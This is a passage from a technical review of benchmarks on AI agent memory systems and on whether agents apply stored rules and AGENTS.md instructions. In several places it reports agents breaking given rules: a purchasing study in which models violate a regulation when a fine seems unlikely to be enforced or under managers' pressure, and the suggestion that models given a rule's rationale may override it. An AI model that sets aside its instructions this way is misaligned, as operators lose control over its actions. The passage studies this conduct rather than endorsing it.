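| Mem0 | 66.9% | 1,764 |
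| Zep | 66.0% | 3,911 |
| Best plain retrieval | 61.0% | about 512 |
| LangMem | 58.1% | 127 |

Mem0's clearest advantage over using the full conversation was speed. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 17.1 seconds with the full conversation and at least 1.4 seconds with Mem0.

The comparison with plain retrieval was less fair. Chhikara and colleagues limited plain retrieval to at most two chunks because more would have covered the whole conversation. That is true of their largest chunks (8,192 tokens), but plain retrieval did best with 256-token chunks. Two of those contain about 2% of the conversation and less than a third as much text as Mem0 supplied. Seven would have roughly matched Mem0's amount of text, but they did not test this.

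Mem0 reports that its April 2026 algorithm scores 92.5% on LoCoMo, up from 71.4%, and 94.4% on LongMemEval, up from 67.8%. It also reports 64.1% on BEAM with histories of 1 million tokens and 48.6% with 10 million. Each query used just under 7,000 tokens on average, about as many as BRIDGE used. The BEAM scores are not comparable with BRIDGE's, which come from much shorter histories. The LongMemEval score is 3.5 points above BRIDGE's best, but changing only the model moved BRIDGE's score by more than that. Only a test with the same models and grader could show how much Mem0's design contributes.

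### Where memory systems lose information

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, May 2026) tests each step from storage to use separately. (Dawn Song also co-wrote the BRIDGE study.) A model checks whether the store contains any trace of the needed information, whether it kept the essential details, whether the search returned the information, and whether the answer used it.

In many failures, the memory system lost a condition stated in the text. One text described a man called Thorne who builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system recorded that he builds them and that he tracks his motivation on a chart, but not the threshold. The model therefore had to guess when asked whether Thorne would start a figure at 5 out of 10.

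Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems (Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem) and a plain program that stores whole conversations and searches them by embedding. None was best at everything:

- When a text spread a rule and its condition over three sentences, all four memory systems lost or altered details. Plain retrieval did relatively well on conditions because it keeps the original wording.
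- Some questions required a chain of facts from separate conversations, such as espresso leading to a phone call and the call to a day trip. StructMem, which uses a graph, did well on these, and plain retrieval did poorly.
- Other questions required several compatible preferences, such as all the kinds of hat a user likes. Mem0 did well and StructMem very badly.
- With long personal profiles, Mem0 often failed to store details because its model issued too few commands to add facts.

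Plain retrieval rarely beat all four memory systems on a task, but it often beat at least one. A stronger model inside the memory systems did not generally help and sometimes made results worse, partly because it wrote longer memories. Retrieving more memories helped mainly with the compatible preferences.

People labelled 364 cases to check the automatic grading, and their labels matched the model's in 98.4% of them. They classed 214 cases as failures: 106 in search, 56 in storage, 52 from lost details and none in using retrieved information. The sample mixes tasks and systems, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The tasks also consist of questions about short, artificial texts, which makes retrieved information easy to use.

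### Tasks that span several sessions

MemoryArena, a benchmark by He and colleagues, requires agents to act on what they remember. Each of its 701 tasks is a chain of subtasks, about seven on average, in separate sessions. In the shopping tasks, an agent buys six products, each of which must be compatible with the earlier ones. Other tasks involve planning a trip for a growing group, searching with an additional condition at each step, or working through the results of a mathematics or physics paper.

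The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved with different kinds of memory.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Mathematics | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| BM25 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
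| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 0 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 60 | 17 |

On the 20 physics tasks, the five dedicated memory systems in the study averaged 12% to 14% and the four retrieval systems 17% to 20%, but with so few tasks, a single one changes an average by a full point. Outside stores helped most clearly in search, where the history was longest. They also slowed the agent down. A subtask averaged 74 seconds with the full history, 90 to 107 with retrieval and 99 to 133 with dedicated memory.

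Scores are low partly because the agent has to get every step right. With the full history, GPT-5-mini got 58% of the purchases right. If the six purchases in each shopping task were independent and equally hard, it would complete 0.58⁶, or about 4%, of the tasks. It completed 1%, which fits He and colleagues' finding that success falls at later steps.

Two travel cases show how a rewritten memory can help or harm an agent. In the first, a traveller wanted a breakfast priced within 10% of another traveller's $48 lunch ($43.20 to $52.80). Letta gave the agent about 3,000 characters that included the lunch's price, and the agent chose a $45 breakfast. When given the full history of about 20,000 characters, it chose a $19 one. In the second case, Letta's memory left out the trip's dates and starting city, and the agent searched for a flight from New York in March 2026 instead of from St. Petersburg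 in March 2022.

In the travel tasks, the original text helped more when the model was stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 89% of the travellers' constraints on average with the full history, 42% with embedding search and 15% with Letta. It still completed none of the trips. Such differences can be hard to see with a weak model. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model, every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with credit for partly correct plans.

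Agents often fail even when they have the right information, so missing information explains only some of the failures. He and colleagues took agents that already had the full history and also gave them the correct results of earlier subtasks and short descriptions of how to do the work. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, from 6% to 11% in search, from 0% to 5% in travel and from 1% to about 3% in shopping. BM25 reached 28% in search, so these figures are not an upper limit on what better memory could achieve.

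Memory makes a much larger difference when a task depends on one or two personal facts. *ColaBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 349 tasks about health and daily life in which an agent must find a rule in a document collection and apply it to the user. In one task, the user asks about a grant for people who care for a relative. The grant requires the relative to live with the applicant, but the user mentioned living alone in an earlier conversation about meals.

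In ColaBench, an agent that could search the documents but had no memory of the user answered 6.6% of the questions correctly. With Mem0, Graphiti or A-MEM, it answered 79.9% to 81.4% correctly. These three systems differ by at most five tasks, so ColaBench also shows no clear difference between them. MemKB, a system from ColaBench's developers, reached 86.3%. It puts a summary of the user's circumstances in the prompt from the start and links memories to relevant documents. The study shows that having a memory helps, but it did not test plain retrieval from the original conversations, so it does not show whether rewriting them into memories is better.

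A model classified MemKB's 48 failures by their main cause. In 17, the agent assumed something about the user that the history did not support. For instance, the agent treated one user's prescription pain medicine as an opioid, though its type was unknown. Another 12 failures came from misapplying a rule, and in 7 of those the key evidence was fully visible to the agent.

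## Why agents retrieve a rule and do not apply it

An agent can have a rule in its prompt and still break it. In the rate-limiting scenario, BRIDGE retrieved its note about the session where the user said that public endpoints need rate limiting. The model then wrote a password-reset endpoint that was otherwise correct but had no rate limiting, and ended by suggesting, "Consider rate limiting this endpoint to prevent abuse." With LangMem, the same model put the limit into the code and explained that the project required it. Both prompts included an instruction to apply remembered rules even when the request did not mention them.

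### Five tests of acting on a memory

The scenario comes from a set of five tests by Liu and colleagues, each with 20 software scenarios. The final request never mentions the memory it depends on, and a model from another company grades the agent's work.

The first test uses a rule that the user mentions once, in passing, in one of ten sessions. The second uses a ban, such as a team's ban on `eval()`, a Python function that runs any text as code, after an attacker exploited it. The user later asks for a program that calculates formulas typed into a form, for which `eval()` is the obvious tool. In the third and fourth tests, nobody states what the agent should do, so it has to follow the user's past practice in a new case. In the third, the user's earlier code shares four conventions, and in the fourth, the user handles several incidents with the same steps. The fifth test reuses the scenarios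 from the first but adds four follow-up messages from a simulated user, and the agent must still be following the rule at the end.

The table gives pass rates in percent. For conventions and procedures, the pass rate is the share of individual conventions or steps that the agent followed.

| Test | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | 40 | 80 | 70 | 35 | 90 |
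| Stated ban | 75 | 90 | 65 | 55 | 95 |
| Coding style shown by example | 46 | 47 | 76 | 81 | 95 |
| Procedure shown by example | 50 | 55 | 49 | 88 | 84 |
| Rule over several turns | 55 | 75 | 70 | 40 | 95 |

The last column is a reference point and can't be fairly compared with the others. Its results come from GPT-5 with a prompt to list the applicable rules before answering, while the memory systems used the weaker GPT-4.1-mini.

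LangMem stores memories as separate items, which suits stated rules but leaves it with nothing obvious to store when a pattern appears only in examples. BRIDGE's session notes preserve these patterns, but stated rules are hard to find in them. When Liu and colleagues rewrote LangMem's instructions so that it looked for repeated patterns, its score on procedures rose from 53.5% to 67.4%, still well below BRIDGE's.

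Using LangMem for rules and BRIDGE for patterns would in theory average 82.8% over the five tests, compared with 69.2% for LangMem alone. But a program would have to choose between them from the request, which doesn't indicate which kind of memory is needed. Models that tried to guess were correct 49% to 61% of the time, while always guessing "rule" would have been correct 60% of the time.

### Moving the rule to the top of the prompt

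BRIDGE retrieved the block containing the rule in all 20 scenarios of the first test, but the model applied the rule in only 7 (35%). Wording lost in summarization cannot explain most of the 13 failures, because in 12 of them the prompt contained the user's original words, with or without a summary.

Retrieval was easy in this test because each history had only ten short sessions and BRIDGE returns ten blocks, so it probably returned nearly everything. The test therefore measures how well a model uses a rule in its prompt, and provides little evidence of how well BRIDGE would find a rule in a large store.

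Liu and colleagues tested whether presentation was the problem by adding one model call and leaving storage and retrieval unchanged. The call extracted up to six standing instructions from the retrieved notes and put them in a labelled block at the top of the prompt. A control used the extra call to write a general summary of the notes instead. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model applied the rule.

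| What the model received | Original test | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved blocks only | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| General summary at the top | 40.0 | 66.7 |
| Standing instructions at the top | 94.7 | 78.9 |

On the original test, the labelled block of instructions raised the pass rate by 42 points, and the summary did not help. However, the heading above the instructions also included a statement that they remained in force and a command to apply them, while the heading above the summary only labelled its contents as key points. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of picking out the rules from that of the extra command, though a developer could use both. The block did no clear harm on the pattern tests, where the number of conventions and steps that the agent followed barely changed.

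The starting figure of 52.6% differs from the earlier 35% because it comes from a separate run. Over four other runs, BRIDGE's pass rate ranged from 35% to 50%, and LangMem's from 72% to 88%.

LangMem's advantage depended on how much other text resembled the rule. Liu and colleagues made the first test harder by increasing the history from 10 to 24 sessions, then harder still by making the extra sessions cover topics close to the rule. These pass rates are for the 18 scenarios in which no other session revealed the rule.

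| History | BRIDGE | LangMem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 38.9% | 83.3% |
| 24 sessions, extra ones on unrelated topics | 33.3% | 61.5% |
| 24 sessions, extra ones on similar topics | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Storing a rule separately seems to help mainly when few other items resemble it. In the hardest version, BRIDGE also missed the block containing the rule in 3 of 20 scenarios, which limits how much any change to the prompt could help. The general summary worked much better in that version than on the original test, so singling out rules can explain less of the improvement.

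With 20 scenarios, each result changes a pass rate by 5 points, and Liu and colleagues do not interpret differences below about 15 points. A model wrote the scenarios, and the grader checked only whether each answer respected the memory. The main difference between LangMem and BRIDGE stayed in the same direction with two other graders, two other answering models, and 87 new scenarios from hospitals, legal departments and finance teams. All three answering models were small or old by late 2026, and the tests had no live tools. The results are good evidence that presentation can matter a great deal, but they are not good evidence of how often current agents ignore rules.

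### When the request does not resemble the memory

In a larger store, the search may never return the rule. A 2026 benchmark called InMind tests this with personal facts that should change the answer to a request that seems unrelated. For example, if a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, the agent needs to remember the allergy because macarons contain almond flour. The search can miss the allergy because it compares only the text of the request with the text of the stored fact, and neither mentions that macarons contain nuts.

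*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) inserted each of 125 such facts into a history of 47 sessions. When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-5-mini took it into account in 84.0% of its answers. With six memory systems, the figure was at most 14.4%. The systems had stored the facts and could recall up to 100% of them when asked directly, but for the indirect requests they retrieved the needed fact at most 12.0% of the time. Always keeping a user profile in the prompt raised the rate of appropriate answers to 68.8%.

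These figures come from tasks where search is least able to find the relevant memory. The researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because word matching or a small embedding model could connect the fact to the request. But many real rules share at least some vocabulary with the tasks they apply to.

Between the search and the final answer, the model also has to recognise what a passage implies. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested this with 1,000 user preferences and 16 systems. For each preference, they asked one direct question about it and made one request in which it should matter. Their utilisation rate is

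U = (recalled and acted on) / (recalled).

The best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the whole history in its prompt and 54.6% with Mem0's extracted facts, so a shorter, clearer memory can help even if it adds no information.

The researchers then examined 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 recalled a preference but did not act on it. They first added the original conversation to the prompt, which fixed 30.7%, so the search had been at fault there. In another 53.0%, the model had not worked out the preference from the conversation and succeeded only after they stated it outright, for example "This user has a pollen allergy". In the remaining 16.2%, the model failed even with the plain statement.

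Many of these preferences were only implied, which made them harder to recognise than a stated rule. When users had stated their preferences directly, search caused 48.7% of the failures. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) likewise found mixed causes in a test of character dialogue. Of 100 failures, the needed memory was missing from the prompt in 36 and present but unused in 64.

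### Turning corrections into commands

Vahdat and Vaezipoor designed forge_dc, a system that addresses both search and presentation. It turns users' corrections into short commands and shows each one when the agent needs it. They tested it on DC-Bench, their benchmark of 71 scenarios about financial analysis and customer support, released in November 2026. In a typical scenario, a user corrects the agent's work on one company, Acme, and the test is whether the agent applies the correction to another, Beta. Claude Opus 4.7 ran the agent, and GPT-4 graded five runs of each scenario.

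The system processes a correction in several steps:

1. It looks for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead" in the user's messages, and asks a model about unclear cases. This separates corrections from new requests and from messages that accept the work.
2. A second model reads only the agent's tool calls and looks for repeated failures, such as a search that works only after a retry. These can yield rules that no user ever stated.
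3. The program groups successive corrections by the same person until that person accepts the result. A model turns each group into a command and records whether it concerns format or content and at what point it would have prevented the mistake.
4. The program merges duplicates and replaces a person's old rules with their newer ones. If two people disagree, it later uses the rule of whoever is asking, or else the majority's. If there is no majority, it shows neither.
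5. Before the agent starts, the program adds all formatting rules and any content rules that match the request. It puts them in an invented exchange between the user and the assistant at the start of the conversation.
6. After each tool call, it searches again using everything the agent has seen so far, and adds any newly relevant rules to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

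Formatting rules need separate treatment because similarity search retrieves text about the same subject as the request, and a rule about the USD symbol rarely shares a subject with the requests it applies to. A similarity threshold low enough to catch such a rule would also let in many irrelevant items. Showing all formatting rules every time avoids the search but uses a few tokens per rule.

The second search runs after each tool call to find rules that depend on data the agent does not have at the start. Suppose an analyst wants a warning whenever a company has less than a year's cash left. The request may name only the company, so the rule becomes relevant when a tool returns the cash balance.

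The table shows average compliance and the number of tokens that each memory added per query.

| Memory | Compliance | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 |
| Mem0 (facts) | 12% | 25 |
| Zep (facts) | 15% | 4 |
| AWM (procedures from past runs) | 34% | 1,207 |
| Memp (procedures from past runs) | 49% | 1,545 |
| Plain retrieval | 55% | 1,705 |
| Retrieval with labelled chunks | 63% | 1,063 |
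| Graph of past decisions | 70% | 1,651 |
| Graph plus rules from the agent's own failures | 82% | 1,641 |
| forge_dc | 95% | 159 |

Mem0 and Zep supplied so little text that their low scores probably come more from failing to store or find corrections than from a model not following them. Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that other settings might improve both systems.

Some of the gains came fairly clearly from having a model analyse the agent's own failed tool calls. On scenarios where the lesson had to come from those calls, compliance rose from 0% with the graph to 78% with this analysis. In two scenarios with 50 and 100 corrections, plain retrieval scored 0% and forge_dc scored 100%. With five other models, including GPT-5.5, forge_dc scored between 93% and 97%.

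In a further test of 54 scenarios, the researchers left the original conversation in the prompt, so the models did not need to search. Compliance was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% when they added forge_dc. Part of the gain came from new information, because compliance with the lessons from failed tool calls was 0% with the conversation alone. The rest suggests that models follow a compiled command more reliably than the conversation it came from.

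The final version of forge_dc introduced compiled corrections, triggers, conflict handling and the two-stage delivery all at once, so the study does not show how much each contributed to the rise from 82% to 95%. The same team built the system, the benchmark, the grading criteria and the adapted versions of AWM and Memp. Each scenario began with an empty store, whereas a deployed agent would accumulate rules from many unrelated tasks.

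Vahdat and Vaezipoor offer a hypothesis about why a correction that works within a session works less well when a program retrieves it later. During the session, the wrong answer is still in the prompt, and its similarity to the correction may draw the model's attention to the correction. When the correction is retrieved later, the wrong answer is no longer in the prompt. They also suggest that words such as RULE and MUST attract attention whatever the subject, because training strongly rewards following instructions. Nobody has confirmed either idea by examining attention inside a model.

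### Wording

Other experiments have changed only the wording of a rule in the prompt. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to buy office supplies. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the prompt said that a regulation "requires" certified vendors, ten models always complied and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of cases. When it said only that a regulation covered such purchases, compliance stayed at 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash but fell to 40% for Gemini 3 Flash and 32% for Gemma 4 31B. As quoted in the paper, the second wording also omits the duty to use a certified vendor, so the drop reflects missing content as well as a softer tone.

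Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, kept the content closer to constant. They added one rule to the context files of 86 coding tasks, telling the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent marked every such function.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
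|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 |
| Command with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
| "If you add or modify a function, ..." | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| "Never add or modify a function without ..." | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

Wording the rule as a condition reduced compliance in all three models, although the condition was true in every session counted. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the model must first judge whether its action meets the condition, which makes the rule easier to overlook. This could be one reason forge_dc works well, since its program decides when to show a rule and gives the model a command. The study tested only one sentence for each style, so some of the differences may come from the specific wording.

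Adding a reason to a rule did not reliably raise compliance. It made no difference for Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points for Sonnet 5 and raised it by 14 points for gpt-oss-120b, which still mostly failed to follow the rule. Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each of forge_dc's rules and found the same or slightly lower compliance on every model they tested. They suggest that a model given the reason for a rule may evaluate the rule and override it. These results are for reasons given in the prompt, and training a model on the reasons behind rules may work differently.

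Some instructions have little effect even when they are clear. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares two studies of an agent that helped people reflect on a decision. Only one study's prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time, but in both studies the agent asked several at once in about 40% of its turns. The agent followed rules about length and giving advice better than rules about manner, such as challenging the user.

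A model may also remember a rule but apply it badly. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, a 2026 study of poker, putting the decision rule in the prompt did not reliably make three models follow it more often. For Claude Haiku, the difficulty seemed to be applying the rule to a particular hand. Moving such a rule to the top of the prompt would probably not help much.

### Placement, timing and competing text

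The evidence on placement is mixed. The labelled block at the top helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but Tsuchida and colleagues cite earlier work by D. McMillan in which a rule's position within a context file made no difference. The two results are compatible if separating a rule from other text matters more than where the rule appears.

A command at the top can also partly settle conflicts between stored memories and an agent's written procedures. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of a sentence that gave the procedures absolute precedence. Stronger models mostly obeyed it, but even the most compliant one, GPT-OSS, broke the instruction in 10% of conflicts over permissions. The smallest model broke it in 59% and 64% of runs on two kinds of conflict. The sentence did not mention safety, yet in most runs it had the dangerous side effect of turning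 a refusal that protected the user into compliance.

There is less direct evidence that timing matters. Showing a rule just before the relevant action plausibly helps, because the rule is then close to the data it applies to and competes with less text. But forge_dc's results do not isolate this effect. A fair test would compare showing the same commands all at the start with showing each one as it becomes relevant.

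Competing text can make models less likely to follow even a clear command. In their purchasing test, Okamoto and colleagues added that breaking the regulation carried a $2,400 fine and that an audit was unlikely. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%. Pressure from managers and employees also caused many violations. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations across the study, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule. These models gave something else priority over the rule, so making it more prominent may help less than removing the competing incentive or enforcing the rule outside the model.

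### Rules that fire where they do not apply

Making rules more forceful does harm when the search returns the wrong one. One DC-Bench scenario tests whether the agent applies a correction to a case it does not cover. The agent scored 100% with no memory, 40% with plain retrieval, and 0% with each of the three intermediate systems. It scored 100% with forge_dc, which also passed every other scenario that the agent could pass without a memory. However, forge_dc did not always judge conditions correctly. It scored 65% on a scenario meant to keep rules separate and 40% on one about a conditional financial warning.

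A detailed procedure can do more damage than a vague one because the agent can follow it exactly. *STRATA* (2026) describes tasks where the agent has to find a living thing in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science experiments. The memory system Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it word for word and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory solved the task. Linking memories with opposite goals, so that the search also returns a warning and the right procedure, raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

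Memories can also become wrong as a task progresses. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows Claude Opus 5 through a game whose left and right controls swap between levels. In all three runs, the agent carried the direction from level four into level five, where it was wrong. In one run, it corrected the value in its program, then reused the new value in level six, where it was wrong again. In the other two, it rewrote its program to require the direction as an input each time, which gave it a reason to check the direction instead of relying on a stored value.

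*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) identifies three ways that memories from other kinds of work cause failures in coding tasks. The agent can make false assumptions based on a memory that looks relevant, trust a superficial test because of a remembered checking routine, or follow a practice that worked elsewhere instead of what the current task requires. The effect can be subtler in conversation. In one case from *MemSyco-Bench*, an agent gave suitable recommendations to a user who had moved on to Indian classical music, but still connected those recommendations to the user's old interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms.

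Whether showing a rule helps overall depends on how often it fits. Suppose it fits a share a of the tasks in which the program shows it. If it corrects a share g of those tasks and spoils a share h of the others, the success rate changes by

a × g − (1 − a) × h.

This is positive only if a is greater than h / (g + h). For example, a rule that corrects 60% of the tasks it fits and spoils 30% of the rest has to fit more than a third of the tasks in which it appears. If the program always shows the rule, a rule about one type of customer may fail this test, but a rule about currency symbols may pass because it does little harm where there are no amounts of money.

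When a rule causes a failure, a developer has to decide whether to rewrite it or restrict its use. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, describe DiscernMem, a system that tries to make this decision automatically. It manages rules for teams of agents, in which each agent has a role such as writer or critic. After a task, it runs the team again with only one rule m and once more with no rules at all. The effect of the rule on task q is

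Δ(q) = s(q; m) − s(q; ∅),

where s is the team's score. If Δ is negative, a model checks whether the task falls within the rule's recorded conditions. If it does not, the system can record an exception and leave the rule alone. If it does, the model compares the two runs and looks for a specific defect in the rule.

One rule required a critic to keep only the main director when a film listed several. It helped with questions about directors, but the search also returned it for a question about who composed the music for *Step Across the Border*. The critic then rejected the correct answer, Fred Frith, as a director's name, and the score fell from 1 to 0. DiscernMem treated the failure as a problem with the rule's scope and kept its wording. Another rule required an agent to drop a ball only when the target was "reachable and valid", which the agent could not check. The agent repeatedly picked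 up and dropped the same ball, and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.50, so DiscernMem deleted the condition from the rule.

Before accepting a rewritten rule, DiscernMem tests it on the failed task and up to three earlier ones. On each task, the agent must do about as well with the rewritten rule as it does with the old rule and with no rule. In an ablation on planning problems, removing these tests lowered the score from 29.15 to 26.31. Removing the information about roles and conditions lowered it to 27.40, and removing both lowered it to 25.36.

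DiscernMem had the highest average score with all three kinds of agent team, but its advantage over having no memory is smaller than the main results suggest. Hao and colleagues report gains of about 13 points over no memory on planning and coding with one kind of team, but they took the no-memory scores from another paper. When they ran their own program without showing any memories, it scored 26.43 on planning and 80.75 on coding. The full system scored 29.15 and 81.60, gains of 2.7 and 0.9 points. Without either safeguard, the planning score was slightly below the score with no memories shown, so unchecked rules may not have helped on these 60 problems. All the results come from single runs with one small model, Qwen3-4B.

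Showing more rules did not always help either. Planning scores were highest with two memories per agent, and coding scores with one. The method also requires tasks that a program can repeat and score automatically, so it does not work for tasks such as sending an email or changing a live system. DiscernMem never removes exceptions, so one that is too broad can permanently stop a good rule from being used.

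## How coding agents treat written instruction files

Context files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md show how well a coding agent follows written rules when no search is involved. A rule that a program retrieves from past sessions can go missing before the model sees it. A rule in a context file is in the prompt from the first step, so if the agent breaks it, the model had the text and did not act on it. (There are small exceptions. Claude Code reads a context file in a subfolder only when the agent works in that folder.)

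More than 60,000 public code repositories have an instruction file, according to a count cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). A survey of about 2,300 files, cited in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), found that 70% covered implementation details, 68% the architecture of the code and 62% build and run commands, but only 14.5% covered security. The files tend to grow because developers rarely delete old instructions, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026).

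Researchers have measured compliance with these files and task success, which is whether the agent's code passes the tests for the task. Because tests rarely check a rule such as "use the logging module", an agent can pass every test while ignoring the file, or follow the file closely and solve no more tasks than it would without it.

### Task success and cost

Gloaguen and colleagues built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had committed a context file. Each task came from a change the developers had made. A model wrote a standard description of each task and, in most cases, new tests. The researchers reviewed all of these and loosened the tests for 25 tasks. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark drawn from popular repositories without context files.

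Four agents each attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file that a model had generated through the command coding agents provide for creating one. On the new benchmark, they also attempted each task with the developers' own file. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, generated file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated file | New tasks, developers' file |
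|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and by 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Each score on the new tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

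The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and files written by developers raised it by up to 19%. With a context file, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools. When the researchers deleted the instructions about testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, and its success rate barely changed (68.1% with the full file, 66.7% without those instructions). Much of the extra cost seems to come from agents following the file's instructions.

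Many context files include an overview of the code to help the agent find its way around, but in this study agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing with a context file as without one. GPT-5.1 Mini took more, partly because it kept opening the context file although the text was already in its prompt. One reason the overviews did not help may be that they repeat the project's other documentation. After the researchers removed all other documentation, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7% for the three agents they tested, and did better than the developers' files. A context file may therefore be more useful in a poorly documented project than the main results suggest.

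An earlier study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026), reported that context files save effort. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, attempted 124 small changes from 10 repositories, both with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, a drop of 28.6%. The model's median output fell by 16.6%, from 2,925 tokens to 2,440, but its median input was 3.4% higher.

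The two studies differ in ways that could explain the opposite results:

- Lulla and colleagues used only files that developers had written and that covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions. Most of the evidence for higher costs in the other study concerns generated files.
- They limited the changes to 100 lines in at most five files. The changes behind Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks averaged 119 lines, and the largest had 1,973.
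- They measured time and tokens, while the other study measured steps and dollars.
- They did not test whether the agent's code worked. They inspected 50 of the results and confirmed only that these were real attempts at the task.

The last difference matters most. A run can be shorter because the agent found the right code sooner or because it checked its work less, and these measurements cannot distinguish the two. The closest match in the other study is GPT-5.2 in Codex with developers' files. There, the average number of steps rose from 12.1 to 13.6 and the average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54, but both estimates are imprecise. A context file might shorten small jobs, where most of the work is finding the right code, and lengthen larger ones by requiring more checks, though neither study tested this.

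### Compliance in real projects

Voria and colleagues looked for evidence that agents had followed context files in code they had already contributed to public projects. They linked 621 versions of these files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. A model extracted the instructions from the files. For each suitable instruction, another model wrote ten programs to check compliance and ten examples to test them on. The researchers kept a program if it handled at least two examples correctly and another of the ten programs largely agreed with it.

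Most instructions dropped out along the way.

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instructions in the files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, actionable and visible in the resulting files | 6,552 |
| With an accepted checking program | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit to check | 2,053 |

Agents followed 54.4% of the remaining 2,053 instructions in every relevant commit, 8.3% in some, and 37.3% in none. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but few instructions had a rate near that figure.

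Part of the split is due to small samples. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and 26.3% had exactly one, so agents could only have followed them 0% or 100% of the time. But the split mostly remains among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% of which agents followed either always or never.

Errors in the checking programs are a more serious problem. When one of the researchers reviewed 94 of them, only 67 (71.3%) checked the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction as the requirement. If a file illustrates a naming rule with one filename, such a program may require that exact filename. It would then fail nearly every commit, and the agent would seem never to follow the rule. Other programs overstated compliance by reporting it when a commit contained nothing to check. The programs also examined whole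 files, so they could count existing violations against the agent. The study is good evidence that compliance varies greatly between instructions, but the figure of 37.3% is uncertain.

The study also does not show what the agents would have done without the file. Some of the instructions they always followed may describe what they would have done anyway.

Agents followed instructions about how to write code 63.6% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% for instructions about testing. They followed rules about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, only 34.0% of the time, but this average covers just 50 instructions. Copilot's average was 66.0% and Claude Code's was 52.2%. Part of that gap could be because developers ask different things of the two agents.

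These results seem to conflict with Gloaguen and colleagues' conclusion that agents follow context files well, which they based on how often agents used particular tools. Agents ran uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For repository-specific tools, the averages were 2.5 and less than 0.05.

Those numbers show that the file changes what agents do, but they are not compliance rates. An average of 1.6 uses per task could mean one or two uses in every task, or 16 uses in one task out of ten. The two studies also cover largely different instructions. Voria and colleagues excluded instructions such as "Run the linter", which leave no trace in the finished code, while the other study's evidence consists of commands. Agents may be more likely to follow a command that helps them finish the task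 than a convention the task does not depend on.

### File layout and long sessions

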